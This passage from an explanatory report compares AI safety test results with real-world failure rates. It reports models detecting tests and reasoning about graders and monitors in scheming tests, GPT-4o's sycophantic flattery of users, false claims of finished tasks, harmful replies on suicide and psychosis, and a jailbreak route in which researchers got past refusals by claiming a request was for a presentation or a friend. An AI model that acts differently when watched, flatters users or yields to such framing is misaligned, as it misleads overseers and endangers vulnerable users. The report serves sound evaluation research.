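The study therefore tested how well hard-case scores predict failures in real use, a task OpenAI had said they were not suited to. The scores predicted poorly, which supports OpenAI's warning. But the study didn't measure whether the hard sets find dangerous weaknesses, so it doesn't show that they fail to find them.

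### Whether the model can tell that it is being tested

A test can also mislead when the model detects that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A model that behaves better when it detects a test will fail less often in testing than in use, even in identical situations, so reweighting the test cases cannot correct for this.

Williams and colleagues gave complete transcripts from GPT-5.2 to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Many of its mistakes on real conversations involved users who were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

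A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. The researchers therefore also searched the model's written reasoning for explicit remarks that someone was testing its alignment, and for metagaming, which is reasoning about how others would grade or monitor it.

| Source of the transcripts | Labelled as a test when asked | Remarks on being tested | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
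| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| AIME, a mathematics competition | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

The detector almost always identified the mathematics questions as tests, but GPT-5.2 rarely reasoned about being graded while solving them. In the tests for scheming, which check whether a model pursues a hidden aim, GPT-5.2 often reasoned about being graded, and the monitors classified this reasoning as influencing what it did next.

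The traditional tests in this comparison covered scheming, cheating, coding, mathematics and question answering, and none was a set of hard chat prompts. Many contained obvious clues that they were tests, such as an exam format or an instruction to save the answer in a file called solution.py. The Production Benchmarks consist of real conversations, and OpenAI says its tests drawn from real traffic don't have this problem. That is plausible, but the study gives no detection rate for them. It is less certain that the tests with simulated users avoid the problem, because a program writes the user's side and a model might detect this.

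Simulation may also be losing some of its advantage. OpenAI simulated coding tasks from inside the company and found signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of GPT-6 Astra's transcripts, 2.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's and 0.76% of the original traffic. Both models faced the same tasks, so Astra was more inclined to suspect a test. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI left out every task on which either model had shown awareness. Astra's suspicions therefore don't seem to explain the improvement, although this check can only exclude awareness that a model puts into words.

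### What outsiders can check with public conversations

Outside researchers can replay the public WildChat conversations, but the resulting predictions are off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent private data. Williams and colleagues also found that predictions based on WildChat were right about which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

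In a companion study with five OpenAI models, Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of the WildChat estimates were within about 11-fold of the real rate. An outsider can therefore use the method to distinguish a failure in one reply in 1,000 from a failure in one in 100,000, but usually not 5 in 100,000 from 10 in 100,000. The method also detected calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to the real rate, although people wrote the WildChat prompts while using much older models that didn't have that fault.

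The errors in six categories linked to tool use, such as false claims of having completed a task, averaged about 37 times those in the remaining categories. WildChat's chats are mostly short, and few involve a long task.

Companies usually don't publish a model's full reasoning, which is another obstacle for outsiders. Williams and colleagues repeated the analysis with the reasoning hidden from the grader. For misaligned conduct, the mean error rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance. Some kinds of deception may still be impossible to judge without the reasoning, because the judgment depends on what the model believed when it wrote the reply.

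Within these limits, a university or regulator could check whether a developer's published rates for common failures are roughly right. It could also compare models from different companies on the same conversations, which the companies can't do with their private data. Sheahan and Carroll did this with 15 models from four companies, using an OpenAI model as the judge, which they warn may have favoured OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge instead reversed the ranking of only 5 of the 105 pairs of models, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so both judges could share the same bias.

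Outside groups can still learn little about failures in sensitive conversations by replaying real ones. At GPT-5.4's failure rate for self-harm in real use, 100,000 replayed conversations would contain about four failures, too few to compare two models or follow a trend. To learn more, an outside group would need many more conversations or a hard test set of its own.

### Where OpenAI publishes both results

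The GPT-5.5 system card of April 2026 gives hard-case scores, followed directly by forecasts from replayed GPT-5.4 conversations, including the 0.056% for harassment. OpenAI calls the forecasting system experimental and says that some of its estimates had significant biases. OpenAI could see these biases because replays of GPT-5.4 gave different rates from GPT-5.4's real traffic.

The April card gives only the harassment forecast as a number in its text and shows the rest in a chart. The July card for GPT-5.6 still included both kinds of result, although OpenAI ran the simulation for only one of its three models, Sol. The simulation forecast that 8.6 in every 100,000 of Sol's turns would break the harassment policy, less than a sixth of the 56 forecast for GPT-5.5 in April. The gap must come largely from changes in the method, because OpenAI also ran GPT-5.5 through the new simulation and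 found no significant difference between the two models on harassment.

Only two differences between Sol and GPT-5.5 passed OpenAI's statistical test. The forecast rate for sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07%, and the rate for mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI used a lenient 10% threshold and didn't adjust for testing several categories, so with ten categories it should expect about one false alarm.

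The mental health result can be compared directly with a hard test in the same card. In conversations with simulated users, GPT-5.5 failed 18% of the time and Sol failed 0.9% of the time, a 95% reduction. For ordinary use, OpenAI forecast a reduction of roughly 40%. Sol does better on both measures, but the improvement on the hard test is far larger than users are likely to notice.

OpenAI has since stopped publishing hard-case scores alongside forecasts of real use for chat. In its August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists hard prompts as the only evaluation in its main section on disallowed content. The September card for GPT-6 Astra also includes hard-case results for chat, such as difficult conversations about self-harm, but no forecast of how often the model will fail in ordinary conversations. The card includes deployment simulation only for coding work inside the company, where Astra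 received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. OpenAI cautions that these results are a weak guide to how Astra behaves outside the company.

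## Cases and trials that compare tests with actual use

Williams and colleagues could compare hard-case scores with real use only in categories of failure that OpenAI had already defined. In April 2025, OpenAI released a model with a fault that none of its pre-release tests covered.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users even when that was bad for them. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company had seen before the release.

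| Check before release | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good, including on behaviour |
| Live trial with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies, patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model |
| Expert testers | How the model came across in conversation | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |

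The live trial was an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one. OpenAI also ran safety evaluations that could block a release, but these mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health.

No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the process. The company had to weigh good results against the unease of a few testers. It went ahead with the release because users in the trial had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call."

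The live trial had the same weakness as the training, because both relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer agreeable replies. OpenAI had begun using these ratings as one of the signals that reward a model during training. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. A model that had learned to win approval was therefore likely to do well in the trial.

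The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* gives a less forgiving account, in which the update won the A/B tests because users came back more often, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that it was too sycophantic, and management approved it to favour engagement. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. The accounts differ on how clear the warning was, but in both, people who talked to the model had doubts that the measurements did not support.

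OpenAI monitored early use over the weekend and by Sunday saw that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a flawed version could reach many people within a few days.

A hard test set covers only the failures someone thought to test, so a thousand difficult conversations about hate or self-harm would not have revealed this fault unless a grader was also checking for flattery. Measuring real use also misses faults if the developer measures the wrong thing. In the A/B test, ordinary users talked to a sycophantic model, and the results looked good. This single case shows that a serious fault can get past both kinds of measurement, but not how often that happens.

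After the withdrawal, OpenAI began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also promised to block a launch over behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the A/B results look good. The new evaluations check for a fault that OpenAI now knows about. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users try new models early and comment on them, which may matter more for catching unfamiliar faults.

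### GPT-5's sycophancy, measured both ways

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported measurements of sycophancy from both an offline test and live use. The offline test used a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and could draw a bad reply. The live figures came from a random sample of replies in early A/B tests. The table compares GPT-5's main model with the latest GPT-4o.

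| Measurement | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline score | 0.145 | 0.052 | 64% |
| Live use, free accounts | Not published | Not published | 69% |
| Live use, paid accounts | Not published | Not published | 75% |

The reductions are similar even though the offline messages could lead a model into error and the live sample included whatever people happened to ask.

The live and offline results may also measure different things. OpenAI describes the live result as a fall in prevalence, which suggests a share of replies, but calls the offline result a score. During training, OpenAI graded replies by their level of sycophancy. If the offline score is an average of those levels, the two reductions could differ even on identical conversations.

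Suppose a grader scores replies from 0 to 1 and counts any reply that scores above 0.5 as sycophantic. Out of 100 replies from an old model, 10 score 0.8, 20 score 0.3 and 70 score 0. Out of 100 replies from a new model, 3 score 0.8, 10 score 0.3 and 87 score 0. The average score falls 61%, from 0.14 to 0.054, while the share of sycophantic replies falls 70%, from 10% to 3%.

The difference between free and paid accounts may have a similar explanation, since the two groups probably use ChatGPT for different things. It could also be chance, which is hard to rule out because OpenAI did not publish how many replies it graded.

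Unlike a comparison of a model's failure rate with its predecessor's from months earlier, an A/B test runs both models at the same time, so a change in the season or the news affects both. If the developer assigns users at random, any difference larger than chance would explain must come from the version they received. The GPT-4o trial had this strength too, but the effect it isolated was on how much people liked the replies.

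OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward while training GPT-5 on conversations that represented real traffic, so the good offline score on similar messages might partly reflect training towards the test. The live reduction makes this less worrying but doesn't remove the concern entirely, because OpenAI did not say whether the same grader produced both results, and a model could learn to meet one grader's criteria for sycophancy.

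### A controlled trial with human users

An offline test fixes the user's messages in advance, and an A/B test seldom shows whether the user ended up better informed. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026) examined both what users wrote and what they learned. Three doctors wrote ten medical cases and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain each case.

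The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them to act as the patient. They randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use anything they normally would at home, such as a search engine. Participants handled up to two cases each, giving 600 responses per group.

The researchers also gave the cases directly to the models, and later repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient.

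| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, given the full case | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Human participants using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The human participants chose the right course of action about as often as the control group, but the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

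Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. The models named a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of their conversations with participants, compared with 91% to 99% when they were given the full case. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. Even when a model did name a relevant condition, participants often left it out of their answers. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only about a third were right, so participants had to work out which suggestions to trust.

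Small differences in wording could also change the model's advice. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages. The model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

The simulated patients did better than the human ones, and their results varied far less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did. Across these combinations, the simulated patients' results were only weakly related to people's results on choosing a course of action, and not related at all on naming conditions. This is a reason for caution about safety tests with simulated users, although these simulated patients were cooperative and OpenAI designs its simulated users to be adversarial.

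Because participants were randomly assigned, Bean and colleagues can attribute differences between the groups to the tools rather than to the kind of people who choose them. But the participants were acting, without the fear of someone who is really ill. The models also date from 2024. Newer ones would probably score higher on their own, though the researchers think it's unclear whether people using them would do better. The trial covered medical advice, so it doesn't show how often chatbots fail in conversations about suicide or psychosis.

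A scripted case can make a chatbot look better than it is in use, because whoever writes the script knows which facts matter and usually includes them. Suppose a chatbot responds well to 95% of scripted cases in which the user mentions a recent suicide attempt, but only 70% of real users who had recently attempted suicide would mention it. If the chatbot does equally well with those who mention it but responds well to only 40% of those who don't, it would fail 21.5% of these real users, compared with 5% of the scripted cases. Choosing hard cases raises the measured failure rate, but scripts that are too clear lower it, so the rate on hard cases is not a safe upper limit on failures in real use, even for the kind of situation the cases cover.

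### Testing released chatbots from outside

Once a chatbot is public, outsiders can test it without the developer's cooperation. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* describes a test from August 2025, separate from the one that gave the 41% figure. The group's researchers wrote 60 prompts for three invented 13-year-olds, 20 each on self-harm and suicide, eating disorders, and substance abuse. They sent each prompt 20 times and judged 53% of the 1,200 replies harmful. When ChatGPT refused, they could often get an answer by claiming the request was for a presentation or a friend.

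Like the 41%, the 53% describes how ChatGPT handled prompts chosen to test its safeguards, not how often teenagers' conversations go wrong.

Some press coverage kept this distinction. *AI Gave Them Harmful Advice Half the Time* (Vilcarino, 2025) reported that the replies went to researchers posing as 13-year-olds. The Associated Press report *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) added that the stakes are high "even if only a small subset" of users engage with ChatGPT this way. But a video headline on Global News' *‘No guardrails’* (2025) presented the rate as how often ChatGPT had responded dangerously "to users seeking advice." The article below it, a reprint of the Associated Press report, made clear that the users were researchers.

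An Associated Press article by O'Brien and Ortutay describes suicide notes that ChatGPT wrote for the invented profile of a 13-year-old girl. A single example like this shows that such a failure is possible. O'Brien and Ortutay noted that OpenAI did not directly address the findings. The company told the Associated Press that it was still refining how ChatGPT can "identify and respond appropriately in sensitive situations," and that some conversations begin harmlessly before moving to sensitive subjects.

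#### Thirty questions about suicide

In the peer-reviewed study *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested five chatbots in March 2026, using 30 questions from their earlier work. Thirteen psychiatrists and psychologists had rated how risky it would be to answer each question directly, from very low for suicide statistics to very high for most questions about the lethality of methods.

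The researchers put each question to each chatbot 100 times through its public website and 100 times through its application programming interface (API), the connection that other companies use to build products on the model. They then used GPT-4o mini to classify whether each of the 30,000 replies gave a direct answer. Its results matched human reviewers' judgments on 96.3% of a sample of 300 replies.

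The table shows the share of direct answers. The ChatGPT columns add up the study's results for each question.

| Clinicians' risk rating | All five, website | All five, API | ChatGPT, website | ChatGPT, API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high (6 questions) | 4.6% | 24.8% | 5.8% | 0.2% |
| High (5 questions) | 48.4% | 80.1% | 40.6% | 61.4% |
| All 30 questions | 62.2% | 77.4% | 62.5% | 66.7% |

Many of the questions deserve a direct answer, so the bottom row is not a failure rate. In one question, a user says they are having suicidal thoughts and asks for advice. ChatGPT's website gave direct advice in 95 of 100 attempts and Grok's in none, so Grok's lower overall rate is partly due to evasive replies to people asking for help. The very-high-risk row is closer to a failure rate, but it depends on few questions. One question accounted for 25 of the 35 direct answers ChatGPT's website gave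 in this group.

For most of the chatbots, the website was much more cautious than the API on the riskiest questions. ChatGPT was the exception, with 35 direct answers out of 600 on the website and one through the API. The Center for Countering Digital Hate had sent its 1,200 prompts through the API, so its 53% may be too high or too low for the version of ChatGPT that teenagers use. Cantor and colleagues suggest that developers offer outside researchers a stable way to test the consumer version.

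Even the website results leave out part of ordinary use. The researchers started each attempt afresh and turned off memory where they could, which kept earlier attempts from affecting later ones. But many real users have memory on, and OpenAI found after the GPT-4o update that memory can worsen sycophancy in some cases. The study also used only single questions, as is common in outside research. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* notes that most tests of chatbots' replies to suicide-related prompts use one scripted message and one reply.

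Outside testers can check a developer's claim about how its chatbot responds to a particular kind of message. Without usage data, however, they can't tell how many people send such messages or how closely their test prompts resemble real ones. *Beyond Simulations* addresses part of this problem by combining published test prompts, including Cantor and colleagues' 30 questions, with 20,000 real conversations from Ash, a mental health chatbot. Most outside researchers have no such records for ChatGPT.

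### Replies to delusions

JAMA Psychiatry published *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* in March 2026. The researchers wrote 79 statements that someone with psychosis might make, based on a standard clinical interview for people at risk of the illness. They paired each with a control statement of similar length, structure and content but without the psychotic element. On 28 and 29 August 2025, they gave all 158 statements to three versions of ChatGPT, the free one and two that paying users could choose.

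Clinicians rated the 474 replies 0 (completely appropriate), 1 (somewhat appropriate) or 2 (completely inappropriate), without knowing which version had produced them. When the two main raters differed by one point, the researchers used the lower score, which favoured ChatGPT. Because the matched controls were similar in length and phrasing, worse replies are easier to attribute to the psychotic content.

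JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* found that all three versions often gave replies that were inappropriate or only partly appropriate, though GPT-5 did better than the free version. OpenAI's own hard test on mental health, published two months after the researchers collected the chatbot's replies, also found that the August version of GPT-5 did badly. The outside study therefore supports OpenAI's description of the problem, but it can't confirm the improvement OpenAI reported in October because the researchers ran their test before the update.

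For the main comparison, Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* reported that, in the free version, the odds of a worse rating were 43 times as high for psychotic prompts as for control prompts. This describes the odds ratio accurately, but readers can't tell from it how often ChatGPT failed. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 1% of control prompts drew a poor reply, 43 times the odds would mean that about 30% of psychotic prompts did. If 5% of control prompts did, about 69% of psychotic prompts would.

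Dolan (2026), in *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*, used a different number and left the control prompts out of the headline, so a reader could easily think that the free version was 26 times worse than the paid ones. The Washington Times (2026) explained that a person could plausibly make the psychotic statements, but described the controls as statements "from sane individuals," although the researchers had written those too. None of these numbers measures the share of ordinary users, or of users with psychosis, who get a bad reply.

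Hospital records provide evidence of harm to real people, which no set of prompts can. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* examined cases at a large US medical institution in which clinicians had documented that chatbot conversations had worsened a patient's psychosis. Such cases were most common among patients in their first episode. Many followed the release of GPT-4o, but the researchers caution that their design can't establish that the model caused them. Chatbot use was also growing quickly, and clinicians may have become more likely to ask about it.

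The researchers estimated that such cases made up 0.013% of patients with a psychosis diagnosis, and wrote that this is in line with OpenAI's estimates of 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. The similarity means little, because the hospital figure is a share of people already diagnosed with psychosis, while OpenAI's figures cover all users and messages. The hospital figure also counts a case only if a clinician recorded a chatbot's involvement.
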